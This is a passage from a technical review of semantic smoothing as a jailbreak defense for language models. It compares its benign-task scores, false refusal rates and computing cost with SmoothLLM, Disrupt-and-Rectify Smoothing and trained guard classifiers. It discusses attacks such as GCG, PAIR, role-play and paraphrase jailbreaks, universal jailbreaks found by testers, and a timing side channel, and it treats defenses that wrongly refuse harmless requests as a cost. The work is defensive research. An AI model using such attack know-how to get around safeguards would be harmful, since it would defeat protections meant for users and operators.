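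AlpacaEval is lenient too, because it compares responses with those of text-davinci-003, a weak model, so a response can get noticeably worse and still win. In the test by Ji and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's win rate by about a third, from 86.9 to 58.7 percent. Hase and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with the same settings but compared the responses with Vicuna's own and corrected for length, and the win rate fell by more than half, from 61.5 to 27.8 percent. The small AlpacaEval losses that Ji and colleagues report for semantic smoothing might also look larger against a stronger model.

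### Scores with and without the defense

The table shows how well each defended model did on the two instruction tests in Ji and colleagues' experiments, in percent. Higher is better.

| Defense | InstFollow: Vicuna | InstFollow: Llama-2 | InstFollow: GPT-3.5 | AlpacaEval: Vicuna | AlpacaEval: Llama-2 | AlpacaEval: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.7 | 64.3 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
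| Self-screening | 28.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 84.8 |
| Erase-and-check | 22.9 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 86.5 |
| In-context defense | 38.4 | 18.3 | 43.9 | 79.3 | 16.2 | 90.7 |
| Single paraphrase | 29.8 | 29.2 | 52.7 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 84.8 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 18.7 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| Spell check | 42.9 | 29.7 | 53.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 86.5 |
| Summarize | 29.1 | 25.7 | 44.3 | 63.1 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
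| Format | 35.8 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 60.1 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| Uniform ensemble | 30.7 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 81.4 |
| Policy ensemble | 44.2 | 31.1 | 59.4 | 84.4 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two question-answering tests.

| Defense | OpenBookQA: Vicuna | OpenBookQA: Llama-2 | OpenBookQA: GPT-3.5 | PIQA: Vicuna | PIQA: Llama-2 | PIQA: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
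| None | 76.4 | 69.0 | 86.4 | 68.4 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| Self-screening | 74.4 | 52.8 | 83.3 | 62.8 | 39.2 | 75.6 |
| Erase-and-check | 48.6 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 73.8 |
| In-context defense | 71.2 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 27.2 | 77.8 |
| Single paraphrase | 55.2 | 50.8 | 74.9 | 34.8 | 27.8 | 71.4 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 54.2 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 54.5 |
| Spell check | 74.6 | 60.4 | 80.4 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 76.7 |
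| Summarize | 65.6 | 52.4 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 53.4 |
| Format | 64.4 | 56.6 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Uniform ensemble | 71.4 | 47.2 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 34.6 | 63.2 |
| Policy ensemble | 74.8 | 61.2 | 82.5 | 67.4 | 50.4 | 78.5 |

The policy ensemble loses only 1.0 to 2.6 points on each test with Vicuna, and 2.7 to 7.5 points with GPT-3.5-turbo. It has the highest benign scores in all but three cases, although Ji and colleagues write that it has the highest on all three models. The exceptions are Vicuna's OpenBookQA score, where the verb-tense version reached 76.2 percent, and two GPT-3.5-turbo scores, where self-screening or the in-context defense did better.

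The uniform ensemble hurts performance much more, losing 16.1 points on InstFollow with Vicuna and 15.6 with GPT-3.5-turbo, so most of the favorable result depends on choosing the right transformation for each prompt. Summarize and Format, which stop the most attacks, are also among the worst for ordinary requests. With Format, GPT-3.5-turbo's PIQA score fell from 81.2 to 41.8 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rewrites may have dropped one of the answer options or the instruction to choose between them.

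Voting doesn't improve the answers. On GPT-3.5-turbo, where the same model wrote the paraphrases for both defenses, the four scores average 71.0 percent for a single paraphrase and 69.4 percent for ten paraphrases with a vote.

### The uncertain loss on Llama-2

Llama-2's InstFollow score fell from 44.7 to 31.1 percent with the policy ensemble, by far the largest loss among the three models. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama-2's trouble with the rewriting instructions, and the spell-check result supports this explanation. Spell check should barely change a correctly written prompt, yet it lowered Llama-2's score by 15 points and Vicuna's by only 4.

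But the loss may be smaller than it looks, because other groups got lower scores for undefended Llama-2 on the same test than Ji and colleagues did. Hase and colleagues measured 38.3 percent, and Lin and colleagues measured 36.6. With the policy version of SemanticSmooth, Lin and colleagues measured 30.9 percent, almost exactly what Ji and colleagues found. If the lower baselines are right, semantic smoothing lowers Llama-2's score by about 6 or 7 points instead of 14.

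False refusals could also contribute. On AlpacaEval with Llama-2, the uniform ensemble scored 62.3 percent, lower than any of the seven transformations it mixes (the worst, Translate, scored 68.5). Returning a random answer from the mixture should score near their average of 73.6. A vote could push the score lower if different transformations triggered refusals of the same prompts. Suppose the model refused each harmless prompt under four of the seven transformations, with refusals spread evenly across the seven. It would then refuse 57 percent of the prompts under any single transformation, but all of them under a vote over a large, even mixture. Real refusals are surely much rarer than that, and Ji and colleagues don't publish the votes, so the low score remains unexplained.

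### How much of the loss comes from refusals

A defense that only filters prompts, such as a perplexity filter, refuses some requests and leaves the others alone, so any loss has to come from refusals rather than worse answers. Hase and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could catch every GCG attack while rejecting less than 1 percent of AlpacaEval and InstFollow prompts. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that the same kind of filter lowered InstFollow scores by about 1 percent of their original value on all four models in their tests, for example from 38.1 to 37.7 on Vicuna.

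Ji and colleagues publish false refusal rates for two filters, in percent of harmless prompts:

| Filter | InstFollow: Vicuna | InstFollow: Llama-2 | AlpacaEval: Vicuna | AlpacaEval: Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-screening | 10.9 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 25.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 17.5 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 27.3 |

These false refusal rates are too low to fully explain the filters' poor scores on benign requests, although the paper uses them as the explanation. Self-screening refused 10.9 percent of InstFollow prompts on Vicuna, which could lower the score by at most 10.9 points, even if Vicuna would have followed every one of those prompts correctly. The score fell by 18.1 points. The loss is larger than the false refusal rate in seven of the eight combinations. Perhaps the rates and the scores came from different runs, or the filters changed the prompts they accepted.

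Other published "false positive" rates don't measure false refusals. Hase and colleagues report rates of 50 to 90 percent for Llama Guard 3, but the harmless cases in that test appear to be failed jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. An operator would usually be happy to block those prompts.

Ji and colleagues do not report a false refusal rate for SemanticSmooth, and their AlpacaEval scores give only a rough upper limit. With the policy ensemble, Vicuna's win rate fell by 2.5 points from 86.9 percent. If refusals caused the whole drop, the defense wrongly refused about 3 percent of the prompts. The same calculation gives 8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 9 percent for Llama-2. The true rates could be close to zero if rewriting made the answers worse instead. They could also be a few points higher than these estimates, because the sample of 200 prompts is small.

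### What rewriting loses

The benchmarks show the average damage, but rewriting harms some kinds of request much more than others. It often preserves general constraints. When a user asked Vicuna for a film review with no capital letters, all seven rewrites kept that rule. Exact wording is more easily lost, as with the poem's closing line. Once a rewrite has changed the line, the model can't give the user the right text because it never receives the original.

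Quotations are at risk for the same reason. The instruction for Synonym makes no exception for text in quotation marks. Verb tense would change "I eat" to "I ate" in a request to translate the sentence into Spanish. Spell check would ruin a teacher's request to find the mistakes in a student's essay, because it would correct the essay before the model read it. These cases are hypothetical, but they follow from the rewriting instructions that Ji and colleagues print.

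Code is more fragile than prose because changing one name or symbol can break a program. Synonym replacement could rename a function in one place and leave it unchanged in another. A summary could describe the code instead of including it, and a spell checker could fix the error that the user wants explained.

Rewriting can also change numbers and facts. Vicuna's French version of the investigator story dropped a word, so a man who had died of a "seemingly natural cause" died of an "apparent cause". In another printed example, Format turned "mail fraud" into "email fraud". Both mistakes happened in attack prompts, where they do no harm, but the same kind of mistake in a medical or legal question would give the user a fluent answer to a different question. The user doesn't see the rewritten prompt, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

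Long documents combine all these problems. If someone pastes in a contract and asks about one clause, each rewrite has to reproduce the whole contract, and a single missing "not" could reverse the answer. The Summarize transformation would shorten the contract before the model searched it. The four benchmarks consist mostly of short prompts, so their scores are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur. An operator could rewrite only the user's question, but an attacker could then hide the jailbreak in the attached text.

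### Does the policy network's advantage hold elsewhere?

In both the preprint and the conference version, the policy network's benign training prompts came only from InstFollow. Ji and colleagues write that these 50 prompts differ from those in the evaluation. But they report results on 541 test prompts, the size of the whole collection, so at least one of these statements must be inexact. An overlap of 50 prompts would affect 9 percent of the test and probably wouldn't change the score much, since the network only chooses a transformation.

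The other three benchmarks are better evidence because none of their prompts were used to train the network. On Vicuna, the policy ensemble beat the uniform ensemble by 16.2 points on AlpacaEval, 3.4 on OpenBookQA and 10.5 on PIQA. It also scored higher on all three benchmarks with Llama-2 and GPT-3.5-turbo. What the network learned evidently carries over to other ordinary prompts. However, its training set contained no harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so these results don't show how it would handle them.

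*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* provides an outside check on InstFollow. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each defended model followed.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| SemanticSmooth, uniform | 25.2 | 21.3 | 42.5 | 52.2 |
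| SemanticSmooth, policy | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, uniform | 30.5 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the policy version of SemanticSmooth kept 93 percent of the original score for both Vicuna and GPT-3.5-turbo. Ji and colleagues found 94 percent for Vicuna and 92 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The results are close, although both groups used the same benchmark and Lin and colleagues copied the training method.

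Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing does slightly better than SemanticSmooth. On Vicuna, its policy version scored 36.7 percent and SemanticSmooth's policy version scored 35.4 percent, a difference of about seven prompts out of 541. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer method scored higher on all four models.

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing's whole lead over SemanticSmooth could come from how the two defenses answer accepted requests. SemanticSmooth answers a rewritten prompt, while the formula in Lin and colleagues' paper returns an answer to the original. Answering the original would save SemanticSmooth up to 2.7 points on Vicuna, twice the gap between the two methods. If Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing did answer the original prompts, its policy scores would imply believable false refusal rates of roughly 3 to 8 percent, depending on the model.

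The uniform version's results are harder to explain. By the same calculation, its false refusal rates would be 11 to 22 percent, which is implausible. But if it answered the repaired copies, it is unclear why it beat uniform SemanticSmooth by 4 to 10 points on every model. Both use the same seven transformations, and damaging a harmless prompt first shouldn't improve the final answer. Differences in the repair instructions might explain the gap. Running both defenses with the same rule for the final answer would show whether the extra damage step helps honest users.

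### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

False refusals are most likely for questions that use alarming words for innocent reasons, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure these refusals, but Ji et al., Lin et al. and Hase et al. don't report results on either.

Ji and colleagues could fairly easily have tested semantic smoothing on benign requests, because JailbreakBench contains 100 of them alongside the 100 harmful ones they used. Robey's thesis includes refusal rates for Vicuna and Llama-2 on all 100 benign requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* lists "keeping benign utility" among what semantic smoothing relies on, but its test collection consists of jailbreaks.

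In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure false refusals separately from answer quality. They compare how many harmless prompts their own detector, SmoothLLM and other defenses flag as attacks. For Vicuna, they use 400 prompts from AlpacaEval and 2,000 from QNLI, a test in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The sample is large enough to measure a rate of 1 percent fairly well. But these are ordinary prompts, so a low rate on them wouldn't show how a defense handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a worried parent's question about poisons.

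The defense may wrongly refuse such questions. In the investigator attack, Summarize and Format kept the mystery but dropped the role that the attacker had given the model, and Vicuna refused both rewrites. Honest users also explain who they are or why they are asking, and a rewrite could drop that too. A nurse might ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous so that she can warn her patients, and a summary might keep only the question about the dose. The policy network could make this worse. It learned to tell jailbreaks from InstFollow prompts, so it may treat an alarming question as an attack and choose Summarize and Format. If the model then refuses most of the rewrites, the majority vote makes the refusal more certain.

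There is little direct evidence on false refusals. In *Blind, Not Weak*, summarizing prompts slightly reduced refusals of borderline but harmless requests, though not on every model. This makes a large increase in false refusals less likely, but the experiment used only one transformation and no policy network, so it doesn't show how the policy ensemble would affect them.

### Users who write in other languages

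Ji and colleagues designed SemanticSmooth for English. The rewriting instructions describe the input as "an english instruction", and Translate adds a request to answer in English. In the uniform ensemble, one copy in seven goes through Translate on average, so a user whose Spanish prompt passes the vote has roughly a one-in-seven chance of receiving an answer to a copy that asks for English. A user who asks in English for a reply in Hindi has a similar problem, because the translated copy contains conflicting instructions.

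Other effects are harder to predict. The model may paraphrase less accurately in a language it knows less well. The policy network's sentence encoder learned mainly from English text, so the network could treat an ordinary Bengali question as an attack, or apply only a spell check to a Bengali attack. None of the experiments by Ji and colleagues, Lin and colleagues or Hase and colleagues measures answer quality or false refusals separately for non-English users.

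### Why a small false refusal rate matters

Attacks are rare, so even a low false refusal rate can affect many more honest users than attackers. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that the defense refuses 80 percent of attacks and wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would refuse about ten harmless ones, and only about 7 percent of its refusals would be of attacks.

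The attack rate is invented, and real traffic varies a lot between services. With the same traffic, erase-and-check on Vicuna would refuse about 175 harmless requests for each attack, based on the 17.5 percent false refusal rate that Ji and colleagues measured on InstFollow. That makes it impractical despite its low attack success rates. SemanticSmooth would refuse up to 30, based on its rough ceiling of 3 percent on Vicuna. It would also distort some answers, since everyone whose request passes the vote gets an answer to a rewritten version of it.

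In this example, a defense would need a false refusal rate of about 0.1 percent to refuse no more than one harmless request per attack. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require testing about 3,000 harmless prompts and seeing no refusals. Even if SemanticSmooth had refused none of the 541 InstFollow prompts, that would show only that its false refusal rate on similar prompts is below about 0.6 percent.

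## Latency, computing cost and the comparison with trained classifiers

Semantic smoothing multiplies the computation needed to answer every request, including harmless ones. Extra hardware can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Counting calls and tokens

An undefended chatbot calls the model once per request. SemanticSmooth makes N calls to rewrite the prompt, N to answer the rewrites and, if a language model is the judge, N more to label the answers, so ten copies take 30 calls. The policy network adds very little computation, since a small encoder reads the prompt once. With ten copies, SmoothLLM needs only ten calls if its judge searches for stock phrases, because neither that search nor changing characters requires a model.

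These calls vary in length, so tokens are a better measure. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and an answer has 500, the instructions for rewriting and for judging have 100 each, and a verdict has ten. Suppose also that the judge reads only the answer.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one copy | 300 | 200 |
| Answer it | 200 | 500 |
| Judge the answer | 600 | 10 |
| Total for ten copies | 11,000 | 7,100 |
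| No defense | 200 | 500 |

The defense reads 55 times as many tokens and writes about 14 times as many. Writing usually takes most of the time, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time.

With enough processors, all ten copies can run in parallel. But each copy still goes through rewriting, answering and judging in order, so the model writes 710 tokens in sequence instead of 500. At 50 tokens per second, that takes 14 seconds instead of 10. The operator pays for all 7,100 tokens either way.

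Long documents add much more delay and computation. Suppose a user pastes in a 20,000-token contract and asks a question with a 500-token answer. A faithful rewrite reproduces the whole contract, so writing ten copies and answering each one takes about 205,000 tokens, 410 times as many as the answer alone. At the same speed, each copy and its answer take almost seven minutes, even if every copy has its own processor. Reducing the contract to a 500-token summary would cut the wait to about 20 seconds, but the model would then answer from the summary instead of the full contract.

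Many systems save work by storing a model's intermediate results and reusing them when several calls begin with the same text. This helps SemanticSmooth less than it might, because the editing instruction comes before the user's text and differs between transformations. An operator could put the user's text first, but that would save only the work of processing it, and the model would still have to generate each rewrite.

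### Measured running times

Ji and colleagues timed their defenses on a server with four Nvidia A6000 GPUs, the processors that run the model. The table shows the average time in seconds for 50 GCG prompts on Vicuna-13B.

| Defense | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| In-context defense | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Self-screening | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| Single paraphrase | 1.74 | 0.32 |
| Erase-and-check | 4.38 | 0.54 |
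| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 7.76 | 0.62 |
| SmoothLLM, insertions | 7.83 | 0.67 |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 7.81 | 0.63 |
| Spell check | 40.34 | 2.43 |
| Verb tense | 42.13 | 2.34 |
| Synonym | 44.14 | 2.48 |
| Translate | 45.95 | 2.65 |
| Paraphrase | 48.47 | 2.74 |
| Summarize | 43.82 | 2.27 |
| Format | 58.14 | 3.67 |
| Uniform ensemble | 50.24 | 3.48 |
| Policy ensemble | 51.38 | 3.41 |

They conclude that the method can run in real time "with a 3-second overhead". This matches the four-GPU figures, where the policy ensemble takes 3.41 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for no defense. On one GPU, the overhead is 51 seconds. The policy ensemble takes 14 times as long as no defense on four GPUs and 72 times as long on one.

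The two columns are hard to reconcile. Four GPUs should make a job at most about four times faster, but the policy ensemble ran 15 times faster. Ji and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the one-GPU test processed the copies one at a time, while the four-GPU test processed several together on each GPU, which is much more efficient. In that case, a single GPU that also processed copies together would need less than 51 seconds.

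The undefended times also look too short for answers of up to 200 tokens. Vicuna-13B is about 26 gigabytes at the usual precision, and an A6000 can read its memory at 768 gigabytes per second. The GPU has to read the entire model to write each token for one user, so 200 tokens should take nearly seven seconds. Either most answers were far shorter, or the times are averages over prompts that the server processed together. Such averages would measure how much traffic the server can handle, not how long one person waits.

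Ordinary requests would probably take longer than these attacks, because GCG prompts are short and the defended model refuses most of them, usually in a sentence or two. In tests of ordinary performance, Ji and colleagues had to allow answers of up to 1,024 or 3,072 tokens.

Lin and colleagues also timed Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing using only GCG. They report 7.7 seconds with ten copies, 1.6 seconds with two and 0.7 seconds for the baseline. They describe the two-copy setting as "just one additional query" and conclude that the method has no significant computational overhead.

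That count covers only the answers. Two copies also need two repair rewrites, so the defense makes at least four calls instead of one. If a language model acts as the judge, it makes six. If the vote accepts the prompt, the published procedure then generates another answer to the original question, so an honest user's prompt takes seven calls with a language model judge. The timing test would rarely have included that last call, because the defense refuses almost all GCG prompts. The two-copy setting also increases false refusals.

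Lin and colleagues' ten-copy time averages 0.77 seconds per copy, which leaves almost no time for repair if an undefended answer takes 0.7 seconds. But they label the 0.7-second baseline "N=1", so it may be a one-copy version of the defense that already includes a repair. In that case, the defense would slow down an undefended model by more than the elevenfold difference between their figures.

### Streaming and agents

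Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists streaming and a short wait for the first token among the requirements for a practical safeguard. Semantic smoothing can't show anything until the vote determines whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. In the 200-token example, the user would wait 14 seconds to see any text, even with a processor for every copy. Reasoning models would make the wait longer, since each copy would include its own reasoning.

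Smoothing can also make AI agents repeat actions they take with tools such as email or a payment system. If ten copies of an instruction to pay a bill all run to completion, the agent may pay the bill ten times. It would be safer for each copy only to propose an action, and for the system to carry out one proposal after the vote. The judge would then have to count a proposed action as an answer.

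This design can still miss a harmful task that begins with a harmless action, such as opening a file. The operator would need to repeat the vote at later steps, and an agent that normally calls its model 40 times would make 1,200 calls if every step used ten copies. Rewriting could also change an account number or file name, and the agent might act on the mistake before anyone noticed it.

### Ways to reduce the cost

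The defense could save computation by judging only the beginning of each answer, since a refusal usually shows in the first sentence. The model would write 20 tokens for each copy, and after the vote it would finish one of the accepted answers. In the 200-token example, this cuts the tokens written from 7,100 to 2,780 and lets the answer start streaming after about five seconds. RESTA saves computation in a similar way. However, a model sometimes begins with a neutral remark and refuses later, and the vote would count that refusal as an answer.

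Voting can stop as soon as the remaining copies can't change the verdict. If it takes six answers out of ten to accept a prompt and five refusals to reject it, stopping early saves 40 percent of the calls when every copy is answered and 50 percent when every copy is refused.

However, running the copies one at a time would make the wait much longer. An operator could start six at once and run more only if needed. If the model refuses 5 percent of the copies of a harmless prompt, it would answer all of the first six 74 percent of the time, and users would wait for another round the other 26 percent of the time. A longer wait would also let an attacker infer that the vote was close, which could help them find a better prompt.

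If a smaller model does the rewriting and costs a tenth as much per token as the protected model, the cost of generating text falls by about a quarter in the short example and by almost nine-tenths for the long contract. However, a weaker model may rewrite less accurately, and Llama-2 had trouble even with short prompts. Hase and colleagues also point out that an additional model must itself be protected from attack.

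**Smoothing only suspicious prompts.** A filter that needs little compute could send a small share of traffic to the full defense. If it flagged 5.5 percent of prompts, the average number of calls per request would fall from 30 to 2.6. Most honest users would also get an answer to their original wording. But smoothing can't stop an attack that the filter misses. A perplexity filter would miss nearly all readable jailbreaks, and a filter good enough to catch them might stop most attacks without smoothing. The policy network could also serve as the filter, since it already works much like an attack detector.

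Combining these measures could keep the computing needed for semantic smoothing fairly low. With six copies, 20-token openings and the smaller rewriter, the short example needs the equivalent of about 780 written tokens, compared with 500 without a defense. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested whether semantic smoothing would still protect the model after all these changes.

### What trained classifiers cost

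A guard classifier can inspect a prompt or response without generating a new answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of more than 40 guardrails, lists SemanticSmooth among the guardrails that must wait for the model's responses. It predicts that methods needing several responses will add the most delay.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented alternative. They are language models trained to recognize requests and answers about a defined set of dangers. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and have a language model generate training examples from it. They then paraphrase, translate and otherwise alter the examples. Semantic smoothing applies some of the same transformations to every request, whereas the developers apply them only when preparing the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of transformation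 generally made the classifiers better at detecting attacks.

One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and stops the model if the score gets too high. The answer can still be streamed, but the user may see part of a harmful answer before it is stopped. In one test, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

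The version of the classifiers intended for practical use increased the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7 percent. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The system blocked 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, while the model alone blocked 14 percent.

The better-known human test used a different version. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But that prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so its result doesn't show that the system that uses less computing is as resistant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for the first-generation classifiers in a bug bounty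 program.

### The newer classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs less computation. A linear probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity for signs of harm, monitors every conversation. It sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to a separate classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. The final score combines the results of both stages.

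The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes 8 billion. By the same approximation, each additional smoothing copy would take 54 billion, because the whole model has to run again.

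Anthropic puts the new system's computing overhead at 3.5 percent of the previous generation's overhead, not 3.5 percent of the model's own computation. It estimates that the system increases total computation by roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports this as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent.

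Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over about 1,736 hours of work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, with a 12 percent chance of yielding no more than one. The new system may well be harder to break, but this test alone doesn't establish that. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and substantial effort.

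### How far the comparison goes

| Defense | Added computing cost | Refusals of ordinary requests | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth, policy ensemble | about 14 times the written tokens in the short example | no direct measurement; roughly 3% at most on Vicuna | adaptive PAIR succeeded on 36% of requests to Vicuna |
| Constitutional Classifiers, practical version | 23.7% | 0.38 points more | blocked 95% of automated attacks |
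| Constitutional Classifiers++ | roughly 1% | 0.05% of all traffic flagged | one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

The last column can't be used to rank the defenses because the test conditions differ too much. Ji and colleagues tested a weak model from 2023 and counted its answers to a broad range of harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers used much stronger models and looked for strategies that work across many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that gets the model to answer one question would count as a success in the first test but not as a high-risk vulnerability in the second.

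The classifiers also guard against a much narrower range of requests. Semantic smoothing applies to anything the protected model might refuse, while a classifier needs training data for every new danger. Widening a classifier's scope can also increase false refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four weapon types, the false refusal rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone.

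Classifiers do not fully solve the problem of paraphrase attacks either. Rewording a forbidden question as an innocent one was among the most successful strategies against the first prototype. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these attacks exploited the grading more than the classifier, because a softened question tends to produce a less useful answer.

An operator without Anthropic's resources can use an open guard classifier such as Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. In a test by Hase and colleagues on prepared attacks against Vicuna, it detected 79 of 80 successful GCG attacks, all 89 from a random search, and 55 of 69 from PAIR. It missed a fifth of the PAIR attacks, which is about the same share that got past the policy ensemble in Ji and colleagues' transfer test. However, it needed only one additional call per exchange. The test doesn't provide a usable false refusal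 rate.

The difference in computation is more certain than the difference in protection. A classifier that adds 1 to 24 percent to the computation needs far less than a defense that multiplies it by ten or more, and no plausible measurement error would reverse that. Semantic smoothing is still more practical for an operator who can reach a model only through an online service and can't train a classifier for the relevant topics. Its delay would also matter less for jobs that run overnight.

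### Evidence of use in real products

Ji et al. and Lin et al. describe only laboratory experiments and don't report using semantic smoothing in a commercial product. Companies may still use it, since they often keep their safeguards secret, but there are no published figures from real traffic to compare with those for the classifiers.

Two-stage classifiers, by contrast, have documented use at large companies. Besides Anthropic's month of measurements on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI systems in which a fast classifier looks for high-risk topics, such as biology, and passes matching conversations to a check that uses more computation.
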